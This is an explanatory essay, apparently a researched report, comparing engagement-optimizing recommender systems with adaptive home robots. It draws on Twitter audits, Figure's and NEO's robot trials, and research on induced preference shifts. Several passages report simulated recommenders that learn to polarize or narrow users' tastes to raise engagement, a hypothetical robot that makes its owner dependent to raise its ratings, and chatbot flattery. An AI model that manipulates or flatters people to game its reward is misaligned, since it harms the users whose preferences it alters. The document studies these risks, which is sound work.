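# Adaptive home robots and engagement-optimizing recommenders: where the comparison holds and where it fails

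## How recommenders learn from engagement and how home robots learn from people

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each user and learns from how users respond. Recommenders order the posts in a social-media feed, pick the next video on TikTok and suggest what else to buy. An adaptive robot keeps changing its behaviour after deployment by learning from the people it serves. Adaptive home robots are much newer than recommenders, and the humanoid models that companies advertise for housework are only beginning to ship.

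Recommenders and adaptive home robots both take an action, record how a person reacts and adjust later actions to raise a number, called the reward, that their designers chose. Because a recommender's reward depends on human behaviour, the system can raise it by predicting people more accurately or by changing them so that they want more of what it supplies. Such a change is a well-known hazard of recommenders, and researchers call it an induced preference shift. How far home robots will face the same hazard depends on how closely their learning resembles a recommender's, and the resemblance is loose on several points.

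### One turn of the recommender's loop

A recommender starts from a nearly empty table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A cell holds a rating or a click if the user has responded to that item, and the software predicts the missing cells. *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems* (Huang, Doğan and Gunes, 2026) therefore describes one predominant view of the task as "matrix filling". Collaborative filtering predicts a cell from the behaviour of users with similar rows. Content-based methods predict it from the features of items the same user liked before, and hybrid systems do both. Some neural networks also use the order of clicks within a session to infer what the user wants at that moment.

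On a feed, a turn of the loop begins when the software ranks candidate posts by the engagement it expects, engagement being measured attention or use. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten types of engagement with a tweet, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They included a retweet, a reply and a stay of at least two minutes. A simple way to combine such predictions is a weighted sum:

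score(u, i) = w₁P₁(u, i) + w₂P₂(u, i) + … + wₙPₙ(u, i)

Here Pₖ(u, i) is the predicted probability that user u responds to item i in way k, and the weight wₖ reflects how much the company values that response. The items with the highest scores go to the top of the screen.

As the user scrolls, the system logs every pause, tap and reply. Engineers retrain the model on this log, which shifts its predictions toward whatever drew a response, and the updated model chooses what to show the next time the user opens the app. Users can respond only to what the previous policy showed them (a policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a system uses to pick its next action). Each round of training therefore uses data that earlier rounds helped to produce.

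Platforms also run a slower feedback loop around this one. They compare ranking algorithms on live users in randomized experiments, known as A/B tests, and look for the ones that keep people coming back. The company therefore selects for retention even when the model predicts only the next click.

### Engagement as a proxy

Platforms can't easily observe what a user gets out of a feed. Users rarely state their preferences, such as by answering a survey or pressing a "do not recommend" button, but platforms can collect millions of clicks and viewing times at no extra cost. They therefore treat engagement as a revealed preference and assume that a user who stayed with a post wanted to see it. But a user may stay because a post is useful or because it is infuriating, and viewing time doesn't distinguish between the two.

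A small model makes the problem more exact. Suppose an item has value V to the user and draws engagement E = V + N, where N covers everything else that holds attention. If V and N are independent and normally distributed around zero, the average value of items with engagement e is

e × var(V) / (var(V) + var(N)).

Ranking by engagement then still finds better items, though only part of the apparent gain is real. But if the items that hold people's attention tend to be ones they would rather not see, cov(V, N) is negative. The covariance of value and engagement is var(V) + cov(V, N), so when cov(V, N) is negative enough, the sum is negative and selecting harder on engagement makes the feed worse for the user. This is a case of proxy over-optimization, often called Goodhart's law, which means pushing a stand-in measure so far that it stops tracking what it stood for.

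Milli's team audited Twitter to find out which of these cases describes a real feed. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person and hid them behind an overlay. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. They needed this second set because people choose whom to follow and some choose angry accounts, so comparing popular posts with unpopular ones would not have been enough. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, they described the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also answered questions about ideological leaning and hostility.

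Tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political out-group, by 0.24. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Among political tweets, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75. Readers also felt worse about that out-group after seeing the algorithm's selections, by 0.17.

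Overall, participants liked the algorithm's selection of tweets slightly better than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its selection of political tweets less, by 0.18. Earlier randomized experiments at Twitter had found that the engagement-based timeline makes people spend more time on the platform. Together, the audit and these experiments suggest that engagement is a weak but usable guide to what people say they want over most of the feed, and a misleading one for political tweets.

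Replacing clicks with stated wishes does not fully solve the problem, however. In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility toward those opponents barely changed. The exercise may understate what a platform could do with all its tweets, because it had only twenty to choose from and half of those had been picked for engagement.

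The audit also captured only a single moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users at large. It measured a gap between engagement and stated preference, not a change in preference. For evidence on lasting change, Milli's team point to a 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on users' political animosity over periods of up to three months. That experiment could not detect slower effects, such as writers learning to produce whatever the algorithm favours. The evidence that engagement is a flawed proxy is therefore stronger than the evidence that recommenders change their users.

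### One turn of a home robot's loop

Huang and colleagues divide a robot's response to an owner's request, such as "fold the towels", into three stages. A perception module turns camera images and sound into a description of the scene. A cognition module combines that description with the robot's memory, updates the memory and produces a set of possible actions. An action module picks one and carries it out. Newer systems, called vision-language-action models, combine these stages in a single network that maps sensory input and memory directly to movement.

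The owner may then say "good", pull a towel out of the pile and refold it, or tell the robot that the towels belong in the bathroom. These reactions are explicit feedback, which a person gives on purpose. Implicit feedback is what the robot infers from behaviour, such as a frown, a sharper tone of voice, or nobody asking for the chore again. Some researchers already use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to adapt social robots to people's gestures, facial expressions and speech during the interaction.

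Some kinds of feedback give the learner much more information than others. A thumbs-up gives one bit about a whole chore. A correction such as "Fold it in thirds" identifies both the mistake and the fix. A demonstration supplies the entire sequence of movements, and owners of NEO, a home humanoid from the American-Norwegian company 1X, can give one with a virtual-reality headset and controllers, according to eWeek's *1X Opens US Factory, Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in First Year*. Unlike a recommender, a robot can also look at the towel and see whether the corners meet, without relying on anyone's attention. But only the people in the household can tell it where the towels should go, or whether they want them folded at all.

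Home robots learn from people more slowly than recommenders do. Twitter users view about thirty tweets in a session, by one estimate that Milli and colleagues cite, and the recommender can learn from the response to each one. In a recent test, the robotics company Figure allowed its robot up to three minutes per towel, so thirty towels could take up to an hour and a half.

After a person reacts, the robot may store a note in memory ("towels go in the bathroom") and consult it next time, without changing the underlying network. Many talking robots personalize this way, by adding the user's details and past conversations to a large language model's prompt. The feedback may instead become training data and change the network's weights. Training within one home changes one robot's behaviour for one household, while training a shared model affects every robot that runs it, including robots in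 homes that never gave that feedback.

NEO mixes the two. For a chore the robot has not mastered, an owner can book a session in which a 1X employee controls it remotely through a virtual-reality headset. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports that every such session improves NEO's base model, unless the owner has opted out of sharing data. But the limits an owner sets on where the robot can go in the house apply only to her robot.

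NEO is a service robot, which does chores or guides visitors. Companion robots mainly talk and keep people company, and their feedback loop is closer to a recommender's. The tabletop robots from Realbotix, a Las Vegas company, are an example. They are armless torsos with moving heads and faces, and they converse using commercial language models. New Atlas' *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000* reports that buyers will subscribe to a monthly allowance of at least 10 hours of conversation, and that the first orders are due in 2027. A robot like this produces no physical result to check, such as a folded towel. The evidence that it is doing well is largely that people keep talking to it, which is a form of engagement. The two types overlap in practice, since 1X also advertises that NEO converses and remembers earlier conversations.

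Some researchers want to use recommender techniques in social robots. Huang's team argue that these robots respond well enough to a person's last action but model longer-term preferences poorly, and they propose adding plug-in modules from recommender systems. A ranking function would use a profile of the user to score the robot's possible actions, much as a feed scores posts. The team also include modules for privacy and fairness, and they name filter bubbles among the harms that recommenders can cause. Their proposal is a framework with worked use cases, and it does not specify what the ranking function should optimize. If a designer chooses gaze or length of interaction, the robot will have the same proxy problem as engagement-optimizing recommenders.

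### How far home robots have come by late 2026

Robots still cannot do most household chores reliably. *Where Autonomy Works*, a February 2026 review by Rivière and Denain for the research institute Epoch AI, assessed six household tasks. They judged folding basic laundry and tidying a bedroom to be "validated in lab", meaning that robots had shown most of the required abilities with reasonable reliability under controlled conditions. Cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash and watering plants had significant limits even in the lab, and cooking was at an early research stage. One company, Physical Intelligence, reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Robots took two to ten times as long as people, which Rivière and Denain considered tolerable because a robot can work while its owner is out.

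They thought the main obstacle was transfer, the ability to cope with homes and objects that were absent from the training data. A factory can be arranged around its robots, but a home changes whenever the family buys a new duvet or moves the sofa.

In September 2026, Figure tested whether its robots could overcome this obstacle. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that had contributed no training data, and had robots running its new Helix 2.5 network tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Figure set the following rules in advance, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). To tidy a room, a robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, taking no more than a minute per toy. A folded towel's four corners had to be within about an inch of one another. Partial completion earned no credit, and any human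 intervention for safety counted as a failure.

Figure reports that the robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials. *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a commentary by Леви in the Russian daily Kommersant, reports 237 successes in 420 attempts. Helix 2.5 had been pretrained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people going about everyday activities. Figure also trained a second network with the same task data, architecture and settings but without that pretraining, and it succeeded in 9% of trials (8.3% in the Kommersant account). Figure's evaluators scored the trials blind, so the comparison is good evidence that pretraining on videos of people helps a robot in unfamiliar homes.

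The 56% figure comes from the company, and Gulf News notes that no independent peer review has yet checked it. The homes and objects were unseen, but the robots had practised all three chores elsewhere. On the other hand, the all-or-nothing scoring is severe. A robot that clears a room of 14 toys 56% of the time must handle each toy correctly about 96% of the time, assuming each toy is an independent attempt. A household would still notice how often the room was left unfinished. Rivière and Denain estimate that reliability above 90% in laundry and cleaning would open a large consumer market, and Market Business News reports Figure's caution that it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

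Figure also kept each task's network fixed across all 30 homes, so the robots that produced the 56% result learned nothing from the homes they visited and were not adaptive in the sense defined at the outset. The test measured the starting point from which a robot would begin to adapt. As long as robots start out leaving close to half of all chores unfinished, much of the feedback a family gives will probably be about dropped toys and crooked duvets, with less opportunity for the subtler kinds of influence that people fear from recommenders.

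NEO is nearer to sale, and less is known about what it can do on its own. 1X opened preorders, with refundable deposits, on 28 October 2025. Its *NEO Factory* reports that orders filled the first year's capacity of 10,000 robots in five days. Production began in Hayward, California, at the end of April 2026. According to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, employees had priority for units from the first weeks, to try at home, and 1X plans to reach its first private customers by the end of 2026. Market Business News, writing after Figure's September results, treated those dates as company plans rather than evidence of widespread deployment.

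SMARTmania reports that NEO's first owners will get a robot that manages only basic tasks by itself. Cooking is blocked, and remote experts will be on call for much of the rest. In an early press trial, a person with a headset steered the robot throughout. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. 1X expects NEO to need less expert help as the company's models improve. In January, 1X presented a "world model" that generates a short video of the task and then converts the video into movements, but the system took twelve seconds to plan five seconds of motion and still had trouble with pouring. In July, Vargas (2026) praised the robot's hands in *Home robots can already walk* but found that it still lacked the reliable autonomy that everyday chores demand.

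The argument over whether recommenders foreshadow such robots depends largely on five differences. The entries for robots describe what makers and researchers are trying to build as much as what families have had in their homes.

| | Recommender system | Adaptive home robot |
|---|---|---|
| Users per learner | Everyone on the platform trains a common model | One household, or all the homes that share a maker's model |
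| Speed of feedback | Seconds per item, dozens of items in a session | Minutes per chore; seconds in conversation |
| Richness of feedback | Clicks and viewing time, with occasional ratings | Speech, gesture, correction and demonstration, plus the visible result of a chore |
| Kind of action | Choosing and ordering items on a screen | Moving objects and itself around people; talking |
| Length of relationship | Often years, in short sessions that the user opens and closes | Potentially years of physical presence with the same few people |

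## The view that robots inherit the incentive to change their users

A home robot could differ from a recommender on all five points and still gain by changing the person it serves. Researchers developed the argument for recommenders, but it applies to any system whose reward depends on a person its actions can change. If the argument is right, slower feedback and physical work affect how soon a robot might learn to change its owner, but they don't remove the potential gain from doing so.

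Here, a learner has an "incentive" for a behaviour whenever that behaviour would improve its performance, even if the learner never discovers this. This definition comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) and does not imply that the learner has a motive.

### Three conditions

The incentive exists when three conditions hold. The reward must depend on the user's state, including tastes, skills, moods and beliefs. The system's actions must alter that state. And training must credit those actions with the later gain in reward.

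*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) draws the first two conditions as a path in a causal diagram. In its example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends appear in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics. Users' real interests therefore affect the next click even though the system never observes them. What people read can also change their interests, so the path runs from today's recommendation, through the user's interests, to later clicks and the reward.

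Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term user tampering for when a recommender manipulates its users' opinions along this path to raise long-term engagement. They call tampering "learnable" if it can raise the system's expected reward. They say a system "exploits" it if the trained policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' interests.

Even a system that records people's reactions accurately can gain reward by changing those people. The recommender changes the user, who is part of its environment, and leaves alone the rule that turns clicks into reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this is why several fixes for systems that tamper with their own reward function don't carry over to recommenders. Those fixes assume that hidden facts about the user don't affect what the system observes next, but if that were true of a recommender,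 it couldn't learn what anyone likes. Similarly, a robot's dinners can change what its owner wants even if she rates them sincerely and the robot records her ratings correctly.

The second condition is easy to meet in a home. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, propose that people's preferences depend on what they do, what they are able to do and the surroundings in which they choose. People tend to prefer activities they find easy, and they often start doing something before they like it. A robot that cooks every evening changes what its owner does with her evenings and, eventually, how well she can cook. The paper's framework is preliminary and based on behavioural science, not on a test of any machine, but it includes physical and social influences unrelated to media.

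The other two conditions exclude many robots. A robot rewarded according to the distance between a towel's corners, the standard in Figure's September test, gains nothing from a change in its owner. A robot that learns only by copying a remote operator's movements is not rewarded for how pleased the owner is a month later, and neither is one that only stores a note about where the towels go. The argument applies most directly to robots that learn by reinforcement from their owners' reactions, over a period long enough for a change in the owner to increase the robot's reward.

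### A robot that could teach its owner to cook

Suppose an owner rates her robot once a week from 0 to 1, and these ratings are its reward. If the robot teaches her to cook, she finds the lessons useful but tiring and gives it 0.8 every week. If it instead does all the cooking and discourages her from trying, she gives it 0.6 in the first week because she had wanted to learn. By the second week she is used to being served and has lost interest in cooking, and she gives it 0.95 from then on.

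Over H weeks, the two policies earn:

teaching: 0.8H

dependence: 0.6 + 0.95(H − 1)

After one week, the total reward from teaching is 0.8 and from dependence 0.6. After two weeks, the totals are 1.6 and 1.55. After three, dependence is ahead by 2.5 to 2.4, and its lead grows by 0.15 every week. A learner whose planning horizon (how far ahead it counts reward) is three weeks or more will therefore foster dependence.

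Many learners have no fixed horizon and instead multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every week of delay. The totals are then:

teaching: 0.8 / (1 − γ)

dependence: 0.6 + 0.95γ / (1 − γ)

Multiplying both by (1 − γ) shows that dependence scores higher when 0.6 + 0.35γ > 0.8, or when γ is above about 0.57. A learner need not be far-sighted to pass this threshold, because at γ = 0.57 a rating four weeks away counts for about a tenth as much as one today. A learner that counts only this week's rating has γ = 0, so it teaches instead of creating dependence.

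The calculation assumes one decision a week, but robots make decisions on very different timescales. Suppose the network that moves the arm acts once a second and has a discount factor of 0.99. A reward ten minutes away keeps about 0.2% of its weight, and next week's rating has effectively none. For weekly decisions, the same discount factor is far above the threshold. Any incentive to foster dependence would therefore lie in the part of the software that decides whether to offer a lesson or a meal, and in many robots that part may not be trained on ratings at all.

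### What simulated recommenders learned to do

The cooking example shows that a system can benefit from changing a person. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) used simulated people to test whether a learning system would act on such an incentive. Researchers can't directly observe a real user's preferences, and click logs can't show how that user would have changed under a different recommender.

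Each simulated user had a taste, expressed as an angle, and tended to choose items that matched it. After each choice the taste could shift, following a model from economics in which users move toward tastes they expect the feed to satisfy while giving some weight to their current ones. The researchers started all users near 130° and made their choices less random when their tastes were around 80° or 270°. A recommender gets more engagement from predictable users, so it could gain by steering their tastes toward those angles.

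Carroll and colleagues then trained a second model to infer tastes from behaviour alone. They had 10,000 histories, each recording ten steps of what the recommender offered and what the user chose, and used 7,500 of them for training. The model estimated a user's current taste from her history, then predicted her next choice using an assumed rule for how tastes produce choices. The researchers trained it to predict these choices accurately. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they had the model simulate a choice, added it to the history and repeated the process. In principle, a platform could do this with its own logs before releasing an algorithm.

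Because the forecast does not show which changes are bad, the researchers defined a range of "safe" shifts using two reference points. The first was the user's starting taste. The second was the taste she would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. To penalize a system for moving users away from these tastes, they added two terms to its reward, which measured how well the chosen items would have suited the user if she had each taste.

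The table gives total scores for three of the recommenders, which in this comparison could train on the simulated users directly.

| Recommender | Engagement | Fit with starting tastes | Fit with tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only the next step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Counts long-term reward | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Counts long-term reward, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

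The long-term learner earned 31% more engagement than the short-term one by drawing users' tastes into a single region. Judged by users' initial tastes, the value of what they ended up choosing was slightly negative. The short-term learner pulled users the same way, but less strongly. The penalty brought tastes much closer to the reference points and reduced the long-term learner's engagement by about 30%. The paper describes that loss as slight, but a company that sells advertising might consider it large.

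A real platform would have to train and evaluate with the learned model of its users, which is less reliable. In that version the penalized system still scored much higher, 15.5 against 3.4 on the sum of the three measures. The learned model ranked the two systems correctly but put the unpenalized system's score at 7.2, about twice its true value.

Kasirzadeh and Evans obtained a more striking result with a simpler simulation. Their recommender made 30 suggestions to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own, a simplified version of an effect that some studies of social media have reported. The recommender used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation.

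With left-wing users, the recommender learned a strategy in three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried left-wing and centrist articles to identify the type of user. In the second quarter, it mainly recommended right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on. In the second half, it went back to left-wing articles and got more clicks because the users had become more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and followed the same pattern with partisan users it had not encountered in training. It recommended centrist articles to centrists, whom it could not polarize. The dependence policy in the cooking example is similar, since the robot accepts poor ratings at first and gets better ones once it has changed the person.

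However, polarizing people raised the total only slightly. A crude policy that picked sources at random for the first third of the session, and then kept to whichever had done best, achieved a similar total. A designer could therefore have ruled out the manipulative strategy without lowering the total much. But a small advantage may be enough to make a system learn manipulation, because repeated training runs kept producing that strategy even though a nearly harmless one was almost as good.

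### Whose preferences should count

By the third week, the owner in the cooking example sincerely gives her robot 0.95. It is not obvious that the robot has done anything wrong. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a formalism for this problem. Reinforcement learning normally describes a task by its states, the available actions, the probability of moving from one state to another and a single reward function. They add a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects her judgments, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and an action can change θ as well as the world:

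T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

This is the probability of the next state and the next θ, given the current ones and the action. The same dinner can have two different values, depending on which version of the owner judges it. The problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every version of the person that the system could bring about.

Their main example is a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob. As he is now, Bob never wants to see them, and the first exposure scores −100. It also turns him into a believer, so each later exposure scores +100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, converting him gives a positive total from the third step.

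Carroll and colleagues also prove a result for simple cases in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't return from the second to the first. If the system's long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best it could get without it, then causing the change is optimal over any sufficiently long horizon. Any initial loss of reward affects only how long the horizon has to be. The assumption that the person can't return may not hold in a home, because an owner may take up cooking again after a holiday or when the subscription gets too expensive.

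We can't conclude from the ratings in the cooking example that the system should listen to the original Bob, because the same ratings can describe a change that most people would welcome. Suppose a robot coaxes a man through exercises after a hip operation. He gives it 0.6 in the first week, when the exercises hurt, and 0.95 once he can walk and has come to enjoy them. He would have given a robot that let him rest a steady 0.8. In this case, the robot's influence looks like good care.

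Somebody therefore has to choose whose ratings count. The 2024 paper compares eight rules for making that choice. The table shows how they apply to the cooking robot, assuming that lessons don't change the owner's tastes and that, by her original standards, she would still rate being served at 0.6.

| Rule | Whose ratings count | What the cooking robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The owner as she is each week | Fosters dependence if its horizon is three weeks or more |
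| Final reward | The owner as she is at the end, judging every week | Fosters dependence even over a single week |
| Initial reward | The owner as she was at the start | Teaches, but would keep an already dependent owner dependent |
| Natural shifts reward | The owner as she would have become if the robot had done nothing | Teaches, if she would have gone on wanting to learn |
| Constrained real-time reward | The owner each week, with a ban on altering how her preferences would have developed | Teaches, as long as lessons don't change her tastes |
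| Myopic reward | The owner this week, ignoring the future | Teaches |
| Privileged reward | A version of the owner that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the owner that could come about | Acts only if all of them prefer the result to an inactive robot |

Carroll's team consider recommenders trained by reinforcement learning closest to the real-time rule. They compare the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge answers after reading them, to the final-reward rule. Makers of companion robots that talk through commercial language models may therefore adopt a rule that someone else chose for a different product.

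Several rules do better in the cooking example than they do in general. The initial-reward rule seems to respect the owner, but it fails in a case borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In this case, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it will not make him happy. A system following the rule pushes him to become one and keeps encouraging him after he comes to dislike the life, because the rule counts only his original wish. The constrained rule is also less sensible than it looks. According to Franklin, learning a new skill usually changes what a person likes, so a strict ban on influence could rule out cooking lessons.

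ParetoUD, the authors' own proposal, excludes any policy that some version of the person would judge worse than inaction, then selects the best policy that remains. In Bob's case the only policy left is to do nothing. The authors conclude that all eight rules either allow undesirable influence or are impractically cautious. The hip patient and the cook show why a formula based on ratings alone is unlikely to succeed, though the failure of these eight rules does not prove that every possible rule must fail.

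One response is to ask people what they would like to want. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that systems need to learn these preferences about preferences. They criticize the "safe" shifts in the 2022 simulations because some users welcome the change a recommender causes. The hip patient wants to become someone who exercises, and the cook wanted to become someone who cooks, so asking them would distinguish two cases that their weekly ratings cannot. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could try to change meta-preferences too. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how hard they would be to change.

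### Short-sighted learners and the loop around them

Building robots that count only this week's rating might avoid the problem in the cooking example, but a short horizon encourages some kinds of influence. Clickbait earns a click now but reduces the user's trust in the site later, so only a recommender with a short horizon has an incentive to choose it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A robot that ends every tantrum by giving a child sweets would likewise put the immediate result ahead of later harm.

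A short-sighted learner can also end up changing people for long-term gain if something outside it selects for the results. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, an outer loop compares their performance, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies all their settings.

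Their test was a game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to "cooperate" or "defect". Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 on the next turn, so it represents any behaviour that accepts a loss to change the situation in the learner's favour. A learner that counts only the current turn should always defect. The researchers therefore treated cooperation as a failure, because it showed that an incentive they had tried to hide was affecting behaviour. Short-sighted learners almost never cooperated without the outer loop but often did with it, especially when the population was large and the comparisons were frequent.

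The researchers found the same tendency in a toy news recommender. Seeing an article raised a simulated user's interest in similar ones, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. The recommender learned only to predict clicks. Adding an outer loop that compared 20 learners every ten steps made predictions improve faster and users' interests drift further. The loop increased the drift only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, so a learner apparently had to be fairly accurate before selection could favour changing users' interests. Krueger's team also tried moving learners between environments so that none stayed to benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

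The cooking robot example shows how this could happen in a business. Suppose the maker tests several versions of its software, each of which counts only the current week. By accident of training, one version teaches its users and another makes them dependent. After eight weeks, the teaching version has an average rating of 0.80 and the other has 0.91, so the maker installs the second one everywhere. The maker has selected for an effect that built up over eight weeks, even though each version counted only the current one. Platforms use A/B tests to select ranking algorithms in much the same way.

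An outer loop isn't always necessary. Krueger's team ran a short-sighted Q-learner five times without one, and in three runs it kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its previous action, it tended to be cooperating when it received the reward for having cooperated the turn before, and it credited that reward to its current choice instead of the previous one. A robot with steady habits might make a similar error. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore protects less than the arithmetic of the cooking example suggests.

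### From an incentive to a behaviour

The argument shows more about what robots would gain by changing their users than about whether they will do so. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that is present, one that is "revealed" (a learner with enough capacity and experience would come to act on it), and one that a learner actually pursues. The argument's three conditions establish only that the incentive is present. Kasirzadeh and Evans likewise treat the ability to learn tampering as necessary but not sufficient for a system to exploit it.

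A cooking robot would have to continue through a week of worse ratings before any benefit appeared. It would then have to attribute the later improvement to its own behaviour rather than to a better recipe or the end of a stressful month. How many attempts that takes depends on how many homes it learns from. To avoid this difficulty, Kasirzadeh and Evans used a basic form of Q-learning that, unlike the deep networks in commercial systems, is guaranteed to converge on the best policy.

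The simulations also assume that users can be changed in a profitable direction, which is what is most in doubt about real people. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarization effect into their users, and Krueger's team say they built drift into their news environment. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setup in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not all real settings will be like that. These are reasonable ways to test algorithms. They show that when people can be changed in a profitable direction, ordinary training methods can find that direction without anyone intending it. They don't measure how changeable real people are, or how the gain from changing them compares with easier ways of earning a good rating. For today's unreliable robots, the easiest way is probably to finish the chores.

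There is little evidence from real users, even for recommenders. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues cites two documented problems that fit its analysis, clickbait in recommenders and flattery by language models. Both show that systems trained on human reactions find ways to please people that they would not endorse on reflection. But neither requires a change in what people want, since a person who enjoys a chatbot's flattery may always have enjoyed being flattered. A companion robot trained on its owner's approval could likewise learn to flatter her without changing her preferences.

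## The view that engagement is a sound guide for robots

Roboticists who train robots on engagement usually worry more about people walking away than about manipulation. A tour-guide robot can't show exhibits to visitors who have left, and a tutoring robot can't teach a child who has gone off to play. Recommender designers have years of practice at holding attention, so borrowing their methods is an obvious step.

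### The case from teaching and therapy

*Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism* (2019) calls engagement "inherently tied to learning". It uses the term to mean on-task behaviour, interest in the robot and the task, and a willingness to stay focused. This is a more demanding standard than viewing time, since a child who is on task is already practising. The paper also lists keeping people engaged as a major challenge for long studies outside the laboratory. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) reports the same difficulty in a field deployment, where repeat users became less engaged over time.

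Del Duchetto, Baxter and Hanheide (2020), in *Are you still with me?*, cite research that links engagement to better learning. They work from the hypothesis that high, sustained engagement is a sign that the robot has acted well. Engagement is also a practical reward because it can be estimated from a camera every second, while a test of what somebody has learned comes only at the end, if there is one.

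Suppose a person completes n steps of a lesson or tour and gets an average benefit b from each:

total benefit = n × b

A tutor has to keep the child in the room because a child who doesn't engage gets no benefit. More engagement helps as long as each exercise remains as useful to the child. But a reward that depends only on engagement does not protect that usefulness, and a robot might increase engagement in ways that reduce it, for instance by making every exercise easy.

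Studies of personalized robots give some support to the idea that engagement and benefit rise together. *On the impact of robot personalization on human-robot interaction* (2024), a review, lists a learning companion that increased children's engagement and their use of the words it was teaching. For several other robots, however, the review lists only social benefits, such as rapport, longer interest or engagement itself, so those results can't show that engagement leads to anything else.

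### What Huang's team would borrow

The framework that Huang and colleagues propose gives each user and each possible action a list of numbers, p and q, and scores an action for a user by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

score(u, a) = pᵤ · qₐ

Training adjusts the numbers until the scores match the feedback the robot has recorded. The team wants three levels of user profile. A long-term profile draws on the history of all users, a short-term one uses the latest interactions, and a fine-grained one adds knowledge about the actions, such as whether they serve education or emotional support.

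A feed shows many posts at once, but a robot usually carries out only its top-ranked action and gets feedback on that action alone. Huang's team suggest that the robot keep the rest of the ranking in memory. If the owner interrupts to ask for cleaning first, the robot can move cleaning above the action it had started. They also propose ranking in two stages, as large recommenders do. After lunch, for example, a quick filter would drop meals and energetic activities, and a slower model would rank the remaining options.

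Their third group of modules covers privacy and fairness. Under federated learning, each robot sends updates to a shared model and keeps its recordings at home. "Unlearning" removes the influence of data that a user wants forgotten. Another technique corrects for the robot's own choices by dividing each prediction error by the probability that the robot offered that action. If a robot suggests chess on nine evenings out of ten and music on the other, each evening of music counts nine times as much as an evening of chess.

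This correction stops the robot from mistaking its own habits for the owner's tastes, but it doesn't address any effect that nine evenings of chess have on those tastes. If the owner has come to prefer chess because the robot kept suggesting it, the corrected data will still describe someone who prefers chess. The short-term profile has the same limitation. It computes the new estimate of a user's preferences from the old estimate, the robot's last action and the user's response, and the calculation is the same whether the action revealed a taste or created one.

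Huang and colleagues don't discuss manipulation in the paper, or the possibility that a robot changes its user's preferences. They come closest in their remarks on filter bubbles, which they treat as a bias to correct, and in a paragraph on safety, where they note that personalized behaviour can significantly affect people's well-being and call for work with ethicists, lawyers and policymakers. They could naturally have raised the subject in their use case of a child teaching a robot pupil, where the recommender modules adjust the robot's questions and displays of confusion to keep the child engaged. This may be good teaching, but it also means the robot chooses which emotions to display based on their effect on the child.

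The framework leaves the choice of goal open and the paper contains no experiment, so the paper can't show what would happen if a designer rewarded engagement. A robot in an English museum provides better evidence.

### A museum guide that learned from its visitors

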